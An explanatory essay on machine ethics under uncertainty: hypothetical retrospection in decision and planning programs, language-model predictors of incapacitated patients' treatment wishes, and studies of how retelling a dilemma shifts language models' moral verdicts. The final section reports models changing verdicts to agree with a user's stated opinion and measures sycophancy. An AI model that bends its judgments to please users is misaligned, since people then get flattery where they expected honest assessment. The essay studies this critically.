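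Recommending the book therefore gives the student a 54% chance of passing (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54). The table compares the program's choices with the expected utilities calculated from the same figures.

| What counts morally | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of ignoring | Fully acceptable action | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend | Recommend |
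| A pass is worth 1, discovery −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend | Recommend |
| A pass is worth 1, discovery −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore | Ignore |
| Discovery is in a higher utility class than a pass | No single scale | No single scale | Ignore | Ignore |
| A rule forbids misusing data | Not applicable | Not applicable | Ignore | Ignore |
| A pass is worth 1, and the rule applies | 0.54, leaving out the rule | 0.30, leaving out the rule | Neither | Ignore |

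When only passing matters, the program finds one flaw, in the branch where the system ignores the book and the student fails. Any branch in which a student passes after a recommendation can attack it, and ignoring the book cannot be defended as the choice with better odds. The branch where a student fails after a recommendation can be defended that way, because the recommendation improved the odds of passing.

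Little changes when discovery is made as bad as passing is good. At −5, the attacks reverse because ignoring the book now has slightly better prospects. The system can no longer defend recommending the book if the other students find out.

The rule against misusing data could come from data protection law or from the doctrine of double effect, which forbids bringing about a good result by means of a bad one. Recommending the book breaks the rule in all eight branches and ignoring the book never does, so reasoning from the rule alone favours ignoring it.

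When both the rule and the student's result count, neither action is free of negative retrospection. The rule defeats every argument for recommending the book, so recommending it has an acceptability of 0. Ignoring the book can be criticized when the student fails, so its acceptability is 0.3, the chance that an unaided student passes, and the program picks it. Even if that chance were only 1%, the program would still ignore the book, because 0.01 is greater than 0.

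### Where probability enters the argument

Probability affects the verdict in two ways. It determines which action had better prospects, and so whether a defence succeeds. It also determines how much each flawed branch reduces an action's acceptability.

If all the values belong to one utility class and no rules apply, the program chooses the action with the highest expected utility, barring ties. No attack on that action can succeed, because no other action had a higher expected utility. Every other action has a lower average, so it must have a branch that turns out worse than the best branch of the top action. That branch has no defence, so the other action's acceptability is below 1. In the first three library tests, retrospection therefore adds an explanation to the recommendation but could not have changed it.

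The explanation could still be useful. Kolker and colleagues compare it to an ordinary conversation in which one person says "you should have done the other thing" and the other explains why she would make the same choice again. They claim that this form of reasoning resonates with people, but they offer only the worked example as evidence and don't test how people respond.

Retrospection can differ from expected utility when there are several utility classes. If discovery were in the higher class, the system would ignore the book even if the chance of discovery were one in a million and the book guaranteed a pass. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of someone who sacrifices a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday. The classes make it unnecessary to compare apples with holidays, but they allow a remote possibility to determine the choice,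 much as a moral theory with enormous stakes can when a person maximises expected choiceworthiness.

The other difference appears when moral theories conflict. In the boy's case, removal has slightly better prospects than support on the harm-focused theory (−15 against −20), so the caseworker could not defend support in the 20% of cases where he comes to harm. On the family-rights theory, she could never defend removal. Support therefore has an acceptability of 0.8 and removal has an acceptability of 0, so she should leave him at home with support.

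She reaches this result without credences in the two theories or a common scale for them. But acceptability measures only how often she would be open to reproach, not how serious the reproach would be, so the result would be the same whether the harm were a bruise just bad enough to make removal the better prospect or the boy's death.

Hansson has also stated a rule for dilemmas, which selects the option whose worst violation of moral requirements, seen from any of the imagined viewpoints, is the least serious. To apply it, the caseworker would have to decide whether a child's death is a more serious violation than separating a family. That judgment is easy, but harder cases would again raise the problem of comparing theories.

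### Planning several steps ahead

The library system chooses once between two actions. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extend the method to plans with many steps. They start from a Markov decision process, a model in which a system moves from state to state and each action determines the probability of each possible next state. A policy specifies an action for every state at every time.

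The Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process adds a set of moral theories, the information each theory needs, and a ranking of the theories. A theory might track expected utility, or only whether a policy could ever break the law. If a higher-ranked theory prefers a policy, lower-ranked theories cannot attack it. Theories can also share a rank, which represents moral uncertainty. Unlike credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the ranking cannot express that one theory is slightly more plausible than another.

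Each complete history that a policy could produce now takes the place of a branch. The policy's non-acceptability is

N(*π*) = Σ P(*h*) × A(*h*)

P(*h*) is the probability that policy *π* produces history *h*, and A(*h*) is the number of attacks on the argument from that history. The system selects the policy with the lowest total.

A designer can also include practical goals and costs. Without a limit on costs, a system that manages a company's investments ethically might donate to charity until the company went bankrupt. The designer therefore sets a budget, and the system discards policies whose expected cost is over budget. If several of the remaining policies are equally acceptable, the system chooses the cheapest.

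To find the best policy, the system first searches for policies that no alternative beats on one consideration while at least matching them on all the others. It guides this search with rough estimates of how well things could turn out from each state, so it does not have to examine every state. It then compares the remaining policies by hypothetical retrospection.

Kolker and colleagues validated the method on a dilemma from the philosophy of law. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter her house. In a simple version, new insulin arrives in two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and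 a 10% chance that both die. With each death valued at −10, the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting.

In the full experiment, the delivery arrives in 200 minutes and each step lasts ten minutes. Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step he goes without insulin, and a 20% chance of being caught on his way to Carla's house. Once he takes her supply, she has a 10% chance of dying at each step. One theory considers only Hal's well-being and another considers only Carla's.

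Hal has to wait if Carla's theory ranks higher, and he steals the insulin if his own does. The non-acceptability is 0 in both cases. If the theories rank equally, he steals it with a non-acceptability of 0.109. An absolute rule against stealing raises this to 0.237 but does not change the plan. Under a rule that allows stealing with compensation, Hal leaves the larger of two possible sums, and the non-acceptability is 0.147.

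Kolker and colleagues say that stealing matches intuition because Hal's life is at greater risk. They think the 0.109 probably comes from outcomes in which he steals the insulin and dies anyway. But under their own rule, Hal can defend stealing even in those outcomes because no other policy gives him better prospects, just as the gambler can defend her choice after tails. The figure more plausibly comes from outcomes in which Carla dies. Her expected utility under the plan is −1.10, which implies about an 11% chance of death if a death counts as −10.

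The intuition is also less clear than it seems, because adding Hal's and Carla's expected utilities gives −10.03 for stealing and −10.21 for waiting, almost a tie. Retrospection makes the choice look easy because Hal almost certainly dies if he waits, and every such death counts in full against waiting, since stealing would have improved his chances. Waiting would therefore have a non-acceptability of about 1. But Hal has only about a one in eight chance of living long enough to take the insulin (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128), so in most of these cases trying to steal it would not have saved him.

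The same probability is why the rule against stealing adds just 0.128 to the total, since Hal usually dies before he can break it. In the simple two-hour version, where he is sure to get the insulin if he tries, a rule of equal rank would count against stealing with a probability of 1. Waiting, with a total of 0.84, would then be preferred despite Hal's 84% chance of dying.

The program ran in 52 to 77 milliseconds on a laptop, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. Its search examined 243 of them, or 271 when costs were included, so the estimates saved little work. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of a plan, and the program compares each policy's histories with those of every other policy. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory use to grow exponentially too, and recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical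 scrutiny. Sampling histories at random might help with larger problems.

### Who decides which outcomes to imagine

In the library case, the designers wrote every branch. The later planner works out the histories, but only from states and probabilities that somebody has entered. Hansson advises people to look for the most likely developments that would be hardest to defend, follow each one far enough to include everything morally relevant, and describe them all in the same terms. This guards against listing only the comfortable outcomes, but, as with crime scenarios, no procedure can evaluate a story that nobody has thought of.

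An earlier system, described in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, 2012), shows how much an omission can matter. It combines a logic program with a language for calculating probabilities. The logic program generates possible decisions and their consequences and applies moral preferences, some of which represent the doctrine of double effect. In one example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The five may be able to help one another escape. Each has a 60% chance of getting help, which reduces their chance of dying from 100% to 40%.

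Each person's chance of dying is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64%, and the chance that all five die is 0.64⁵ ≈ 10.7%. The program multiplies this by five, gets about 0.54 deaths, and advises the bystander to do nothing, because diverting the trolley would cause one death. But it has left out every outcome in which one, two, three or four people die. When those are included, the expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, and the same comparison favours diverting the trolley.

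Adding outcomes can also change a verdict. When discovery counts as −5, ignoring the library book has an expected utility of 0.30, against 0.29 for recommending it. Suppose someone adds a 2% chance, valued at −1, that the student later learns the library withheld a useful book. Ignoring the book falls to 0.28, so recommending it becomes fully acceptable. Expected utility changes its recommendation at the same point but shows that the two options are nearly tied, while retrospection rates first one and then the other as fully acceptable.

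How finely someone divides the outcomes may also matter. Read literally, the formula for non-acceptability counts every attacking argument, so splitting one of a rival policy's histories into two similar ones could double the attacks. Kolker and colleagues also describe the measure in words, as the probability of negative retrospection for each theory. That version avoids the problem because it counts a theory at most once per history.

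Remote harms are especially easy to add. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) examines "mere possibility arguments", which support or oppose an action only because it *could* have some consequence. Some are sound. A visitor to an arms factory who puts a newly made pistol to his head for fun should listen to someone who says it might be loaded, even if there is no reason to think it is. But people can produce an unlimited number of these arguments, because almost any action could start a conflict that eventually leads to war, and they can select the ones that support what they already believe.

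Hansson proposes two tests, which he illustrates with nanotechnology:

- **Alternative effects.** Could the action just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much? Devices implanted in the brain could let someone control a person's behaviour, but they could also restore movement to a disabled person.
- **Alternative causes.** Is the consequence just as plausible without the action? Nanotechnology could widen the gap between rich and poor, but so could any other useful technology that received the money instead.

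In the boy's case, someone might object that removing him from home could leave him so resentful of authority that he turns to crime. The test of alternative causes weakens this objection, because neglect at home could have the same effect. If research showed that foster care made crime more likely than staying at home did, the objection would no longer rest on a mere possibility, and the caseworker could include that outcome as a branch with a probability.

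The tests make it harder to win an argument by imagining only one kind of outcome, but they still depend on someone thinking of the opposing possibility and judging it at least as plausible. *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson, 2011) makes hypothetical retrospection the last of five steps. The first four are a search for possibilities that point in different directions, a scientific evaluation of them, the two tests, and an assessment of how serious the remaining possibilities are. Kolker and colleagues automated only hypothetical retrospection.

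Some critics doubt that ethics should begin from imagined futures. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* describes the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's objection that such work makes too many assumptions and then treats hypothetical problems as actual ones, so its focus can become arbitrary. The objection is stronger against judgments about unbuilt technologies than against decisions about a child, because agencies have seen many children go into care and many stay at home. A caseworker can look up how often placements break down, and can ask the boy's teacher and his aunt which outcomes she has missed.

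## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

A 26-year-old woman, S, has a cardiac arrest at home. Doctors save her life, but lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. The hospital asks her family whether to continue feeding her or let her die. She left no instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with this case and proposes training a language model on a patient's own writings and records to predict what that patient would want.

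In many countries, S's relatives are supposed to follow the standard of substituted judgment rather than their own wishes or their view of what is best for her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into the question of what S would decide in her present circumstances if she could, and the moral claim that her family and doctors should do whatever she would decide. Anyone who accepts the claim still has to answer a question of fact about S, and a statistical model might help with that. Under the rival best-interests standard, relatives choose what most promotes her well-being, which is a question about values.

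Most people never write an advance directive, which records a person's wishes in case she loses the ability to decide. Those who do write one often fail to foresee the situation they end up in, so it may not settle what they would want.

### How often relatives predict correctly

Researchers can't ask an incapacitated patient whether a relative correctly predicted their wishes, so they study patients who can still answer. As *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, patients say which treatments they would want in a hypothetical illness, such as a stroke that leaves them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. Surrogates, the people who would decide for them, separately predict their answers.

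Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. According to the summary in *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time, with a 95% interval from 63% to 72%. They were more accurate when the scenario involved the patient's current health (79%) than when it involved dementia (58%). A single informal conversation about the patient's wishes did not make them more accurate.

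The studies reviewed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* have a similar median accuracy, 71%, but their evidence on conversation is more encouraging. In one study of 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher predicted the patient's wishes better than surrogates who had not. Surrogates may learn more from hearing patients explain what matters to them than from asking once about ventilators.

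How impressive 68% is depends on how much patients differ. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 97.5% of 200 patients said they would accept a clot-dissolving drug, and the same percentage of their surrogates predicted acceptance. If the surrogates' answers had been shuffled randomly among the patients, about 95.1% (0.975² + 0.025²) would still have matched, compared with the 96% that did. Kappa, the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that was achieved, is (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18. The surrogates knew what most patients wanted but had little idea which ones were exceptions.

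*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in a Swiss survey that compared the answers of 667 people aged 50 or over with their partners' predictions. When asked whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment if doctors thought recovery of mental capacity unlikely, 81.3% answered correctly. But 94.6% of the sample would forgo it, so always guessing "forgo" would have been more accurate. Some of those who didn't answer correctly said they had no idea. On cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), 27.3% gave the wrong answer. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes for medical treatment rather well or very well. They were more accurate than the rest but still made many mistakes.

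Relatives often assume that the patient shares their own preferences, and some do not try to predict what the patient would want at all. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly educated White women in the United States, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

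### What is statistical and what is biographical

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey a large sample of people about their age, sex, education, religion, health, attitudes and relevant experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various scenarios. They would then fit a statistical model that relates these characteristics to the preferences. When S lost capacity, her doctors would enter her characteristics into the model and get a probability, such as an 80% chance that she would refuse continued feeding.

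The description of S contains a little biography, but the preference is inferred from it entirely by statistics, using what other people said they wanted.

Earp and colleagues' personalised predictor, the P4, starts from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of general text. Developers would fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller collection of text by or about S, such as emails, health records, transcripts of conversations with her doctors, and her answers to questionnaires. They could also include her choices from experiments that made her choose between competing values, if she had taken part in any. Developers could repeat the medically relevant material more often in training, so that it counts for more than her shopping history. If she had left too little text, her relatives could answer questions about her.

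Her doctors or family could then ask the model which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to decide, for example how much say her parents should have.

| | General predictor | Personalised predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Information about S | Age, sex, education, perhaps some attitudes | Her writings, records and past choices, perhaps her relatives' accounts |
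| Information about other people | Survey answers | The general text used to train the original model, perhaps also a survey |
| Step from S to a preference | Correlations among survey respondents | Patterns learned from general text, then adjusted to hers |
| Output | A probability | An answer in words, ideally with a degree of confidence |

The personalised predictor relies on data about other people as well as the patient's own biography. Suppose a survey implies an 80% probability that S would refuse feeding, but in one of her emails she admires a friend who has spent years caring for an unresponsive brother. If 5% of the women who would refuse feeding write something like this, and 40% of those who would accept it do, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (0.20 × 0.40) ÷ (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 67% that she would want it to continue.

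The email is evidence from S's own life, and it reverses the prediction, but how much weight it gets depends on the 5% and the 40%, which describe other women. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but it too has learned from other people's writing what an email like hers tends to imply.

### Tests of the predictors

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first working predictor based on machine learning. They used data on 1,811 people from the Swiss part of a European survey on ageing, the same survey that Meier and colleagues analysed, to predict whether each person would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, a second used information that health records are likely to contain, and a third added richer information about the person's own preferences.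 The highest accuracy was 70.6%, measured on people whose answers were not used in training. All three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did.

The models' lead over the partners is smaller than it looks. Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast by an AI researcher and an emergency physician, reports that partners were right about 58% of the time and that many answered "I don't know". If 27.3% gave a wrong answer, as in Meier and colleagues' sample, then about 15% gave none, and those who answered were right about 68% of the time. The models had to answer for everyone, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison either, but it suggests that partners scored lower mostly because some said they didn't know.

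In Meier and colleagues' survey, 63.3% of respondents wanted CPR, so a rule that predicts "yes" for everybody would be right about 63% of the time in a similar sample. The best model improves on that by roughly seven percentage points. According to the podcast, the model with only demographic data scored a little above 60%, which may be no better than that rule.

The podcast's hosts also report that details such as age and sex predicted the answers better than clinical history or stated values did. This casts some doubt on the idea that personal information matters most, although a ticked box about the importance of not being a burden gives a model much less information than a life story would.

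Tests of language models have been less like clinical practice. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, now an old model, samples of a person's choices between treatments and had it predict that person's other choices. Its accuracy was 53% with five sample questions and 64% with ten, and adding more barely helped. They describe this as comparable to surrogates' accuracy. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), a conference abstract on cancer care, claims that language models predict preferences better than caregivers do, but it assumes that caregivers are right only 50% of the time, far below the 68% in the systematic review.

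Proponents put more hope in a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people about their lives for two hours each and used the interviews to have a language model answer survey questions as each person would. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) write that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But in the study, the model matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If participants repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the model would be right about 68% of the time (0.85 × 0.80). The questions were also about social attitudes and personality rather than treatment choices such as tube feeding.

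No trial appears to have tested either kind of predictor in real decisions about incapacitated patients. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed a detailed prototype of their proposal. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes a project at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. Its lead researcher, Ahmad, had spent most of 2025 on the concept. He hopes the models will be right about two-thirds of the time, which would only match the accuracy of the surrogates in the systematic review.

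Ahmad can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and recovers enough to say what they wanted. Patients who recover may differ from those who die, and a survivor who is glad to be alive may not remember how they felt before. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people shortly before they are likely to lose capacity and, where possible, asking them again after they recover.

### The objection to group statistics

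Even an accurate general predictor might fail to respect S. Two early critics, Sharadin and John, argue that respecting a patient's autonomy requires more than guessing her preference correctly. In John's strong version, a decision made for her should draw only on reasons, values and evidence that she considered herself, or would have. S presumably never considered being a married woman of 26 a reason to stop being fed. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* restates the worry that correlations with race, age or income replace the patient's own values.

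Sharadin compares such predictions to naked statistical evidence, which shows only that most people in the defendant's position are guilty. Courts are reluctant to convict on that basis, but they can acquit when they lack proper evidence. S's doctors have no equivalent option, because continuing to feed her and withdrawing the tube both impose something on her that she may not have wanted. Her husband's judgment may also be no more personal than the statistic, since if he projects his own wishes onto S, he isn't using evidence about her.

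Some critics also demand that whoever predicts S's choice appreciate her reasons for it, which they think a machine cannot do. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If S had told her husband last month that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her doctors would take his word for it even if he had no idea why she felt that way. This is a good answer to these critics, but it doesn't justify using the general predictor, because the husband would be reporting something S said, and the general predictor doesn't draw on her statements. The personalised predictor can, so it partly avoids this objection, although other people's lives still determine how it interprets her words.

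Predictions based on group data can also reproduce injustice. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than White patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this to both historical mistrust and cultural differences in what people want. A model trained on these records would treat a patient's fear of neglect as a wish for more treatment. Removing ethnicity from the model would not solve the problem, because some of the difference reflects what patients actually want.

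Hospital records also don't reliably show what an individual wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences agreed with the care orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. A personalised predictor that gave extra weight to such records would largely learn what the patient's doctors chose.

### Her life story or its wording

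Starke and Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, doubted in a commentary that a language model could apply the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences. They think this requires the "rich relational and narrative experience" that people gain by knowing someone, and they worry that the model would default to the view most common in its original training data. These doubts are a reason to question whether narrative ethics, which looks for the choice that fits a patient's own life, favours a model trained on S's own words.

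Earp and colleagues consider the second problem technical, because developers can control how strongly fine-tuning changes a model. But when S's emails contain nothing relevant, stronger fine-tuning can't supply the missing evidence. The model then has to rely on other data, and a representative survey would be better than text from the internet. One of their own variants takes this approach by training the underlying model on population data first.

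On the first problem, they argue that a predictor doesn't need to understand. It is useful to know that Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows why. They also think a model could offer reasons for people to evaluate. In their example, the model cites a 1990 email in which John told Jack how sad he was that Jack's father couldn't communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive like that himself.

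The example still leaves much to interpret. John may have been stating a settled conviction, or comforting a friend. He may have changed his mind in the following decades, perhaps after nursing his wife through a stroke of her own. Somebody who knew him could say which is likely. A model could also estimate this if he had written about it, but people leave uneven records, and their social media posts often show the life they want others to see. Earp and colleagues respond that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss their wishes with a doctor.

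Most of the evidence that fine-tuned models can imitate a particular person concerns style and argument. A model fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work gave answers convincingly similar to his on questions that were not in its training text. But Dennett published his reasoning for decades, and few patients have written much about artificial feeding.

Relatives may also be wrong about a patient's life story, even if they know her well and their account is coherent. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* used Q-methodology, in which people rank statements by how well they express a point of view, and found that predictions of a patient's life-story narrative were not accurate enough to guide a surrogate's decision.

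A correct account may still leave open what should happen next. An interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025) gives the example of a young person who says that life without legs would not be worth living. Yet some people with devastating injuries, including quadriplegia, report a year later that their quality of life is better than before. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review which found that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Tomlinson raised this difficulty for narrative ethics. S's life could coherently continue with the refusal she would have given at 25 or with an adjustment she never imagined, though adjustment requires a capacity for experience that she may have lost.

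Earp and colleagues agree with the critic Schwan that the model should predict which treatment fits a patient's deeper values, not the decision she would actually make. On this view, a patient who would have refused an infusion because she was terrified of needles should still get it. That seems humane, but it requires someone to decide which of her reactions express her values and which are obstacles to them. It also makes the available tests less informative, because they all measure whether a model reproduces what people say they would choose.

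### What happens to the family's discussion

There are reasons to use a predictor besides accuracy. Surrogates often find these decisions agonising, and more evidence might relieve them of the feeling that everything depends on their guess. A predictor could also help when a patient has no surrogate. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions, of whom 21 supported the idea. The other five would not use a predictor because they decided by the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. Participants also feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

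Critics fear the discussion will stop once a machine has given an answer. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that an exhausted family will find a direct, quantitative answer hard to resist. Rahimzadeh thinks a relative who disagrees with it would have to meet a higher burden of proof. Language models also tend to sound confident whether or not their answers are well supported. Earp and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend that the model's uncertainty be reported, that families be free to ignore its answer, and that people remain responsible for the decision.

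They add that a disagreement with the model could improve the discussion by prompting relatives to explain themselves. A son who insists on further treatment might realise that he is not ready to lose his mother. But the model may be wrong. Suppose there are only two options, the model is right 70% of the time and S's husband 68%, and their errors are independent. The probability that the model is right and the husband wrong is 0.70 × 0.32 = 0.224, and the probability of the reverse is 0.30 × 0.68 = 0.204. The model is then right in only about 52% of their disagreements, which is no reason to overrule him.

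S's parents disagree with her husband. If they are as reliable as he is and equally independent, their opinions cancel out and the probability stays at the model's 70%. The model would therefore be most informative in the kind of dispute where the family might most resent it. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a predictor should demonstrably outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to settle their disputes, and none has clearly done so.

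The calculation also counts the relatives' votes but leaves out what they know about S. Her husband might remember what she said when her grandmother was dying, and her parents might know that she later regretted saying it. An email the model found could be more useful to them than its percentage, because they could tell the doctors what was happening in her life when she wrote it.

Some patients would want their family to have this conversation whatever a model predicted. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still prioritized their family's involvement after learning how often surrogates are mistaken. Handing the decision to a more accurate predictor would override these patients' preference about their own care.

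## How the telling of a dilemma changes a language model's verdict

S's husband and her parents would describe her to a language model in different words, and the model's advice might depend on whose account it read. The model can't check an account by visiting the hospital or questioning a neighbour. When two accounts of the same events lead to different advice, the difference may come from a relevant fact or only from how the story was told.

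### Retelling a quarrel

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The posts date from January to March 2025. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, released between September 2024 and April 2025. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

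Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote every post in eleven ways. The table shows how often a model's verdict on a rewritten post differed from its most common verdict over three runs on the original.

| Type | Change | Example | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Remove a minor sentence | The narrator's height and weight | 7.9% |
| Surface | Change a trivial detail | The conversation takes place over breakfast | 6.9% |
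| Surface | Add an irrelevant sentence | The weather was unusually warm | 8.1% |
| Viewpoint | Keep the first person, drop the forum's language | "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% |
| Viewpoint | Switch to the third person | "The main person" replaces "I" | 27.3% |
| Against the narrator | Admit guilt | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
| Against the narrator | Report other people's criticism | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% |
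| Against the narrator | Admit a pattern | "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% |
| For the narrator | Claim innocence | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| For the narrator | Report other people's support | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% |
| For the narrator | Accuse the other party of a pattern | "This is just how she always acts" | 10.6% |

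Verdicts changed an average of 7.5% of the time after surface changes, 24.3% after changes in viewpoint and 10.8% after persuasion. The surface changes probably had a small effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat them as noise because a model's three runs on an original post disagreed 8.3% of the time. That figure counts cases where only one of the three runs differed, while each rewritten post got only one run. A single new run on the original would differ from the usual verdict perhaps 3% to 6% of the time, which is less than the 7.5% for surface changes.

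In one of the posts, a man has often seen his girlfriend suffer severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asks him to make her Earl Grey tea, he asks if she is sure and tries to nudge her into changing her mind. She feels judged and fears she couldn't tell him if she became anxious later.

| How the post ends | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| He asks whether he is the asshole for questioning her decision | Three models blame no one and one blames her |
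| He writes, "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | Three models switch from blaming no one to blaming him |

Claude's explanation for the second verdict called him paternalistic. He was just as paternalistic in the first version.

The viewpoint result is hard to interpret because more than the viewpoint changed. The original posts were already in the first person, so the "first-person" rewriting kept the viewpoint and removed the forum's slang. This changed 21.3% of verdicts, and switching to the third person added only six percentage points. The instructions printed in the paper also list different labels, such as "You're the Asshole" for the originals and "in the wrong" or "at fault" for the rewritten posts. Someone can be at fault without being an asshole, so the models were partly answering a different question.

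Changing the instructions alone had a similar effect. On 100 original posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Removing the instructions changed 55%. In a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, the share of answers blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2% when the models could reply freely.

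That last drop is probably exaggerated. A model had to sort the free replies into the five verdicts, and it agreed with two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time. Free replies also tend to be gentle, and a gentle reply can still blame somebody. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite critical comments from the same forum so that they acknowledged the other person's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, although the new versions scored higher on common measures of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

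### Changes that should alter a verdict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva distinguish rewritings that preserve the dilemma from those that add to it, so they don't count every change of verdict in the persuasion group as an error. For example, a sensible judge may blame a man more if he admits that he has often reacted this way, because the admission adds a fact about his conduct, while a mention of warm weather adds nothing relevant.

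For several of the rewritings, it is unclear whether the verdict should change. "Most people say I overreacted" is weak evidence, because the narrator chose whom to ask and what to tell them. Adding it raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Claiming innocence also raised that share, by 1.9 points. This could be reasonable if the claim reveals a lack of remorse, and in one post the rewriting also deleted a statement of remorse, "I felt bad for blowing up". Even a surface change can remove something relevant. The sentence about height and weight came from a dispute about body image, and deleting it changed the verdicts of at least three models. Two reviewers who checked 100 rewritings agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

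A user's opinion can change a model's verdict even when it adds no facts about the dilemma. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives the example of someone who left no tip when picking up food. With neutral wording, Qwen3.6-27B found no fault in 14 of 15 runs. After the user added "I think the author is in the wrong", it found fault in 4 of 5 runs. This single example was chosen to illustrate the problem and doesn't show how common such changes are.

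A low rate of verdict changes when a dilemma is retold is not enough to show that a model judges well, because a model that blamed the narrator in every post would never change its verdict. A useful test must also include changes to the story that should affect the verdict and check that they do.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, built such a test for nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In each of three scenarios, an AI agent must act or hold back. One agent works for a financial service and decides whether to answer a customer's question about data policy or just send a link. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of stakes, and ran each combination 100 times. They checked four things:

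- Paraphrasing leaves the verdict alone.
- Rising stakes move the verdict in one direction only, if they move it at all.
- The model does not act in about half the runs and hold back in the other half.
- The model takes an option that everyone involved prefers and the authorities permit, when there is one.

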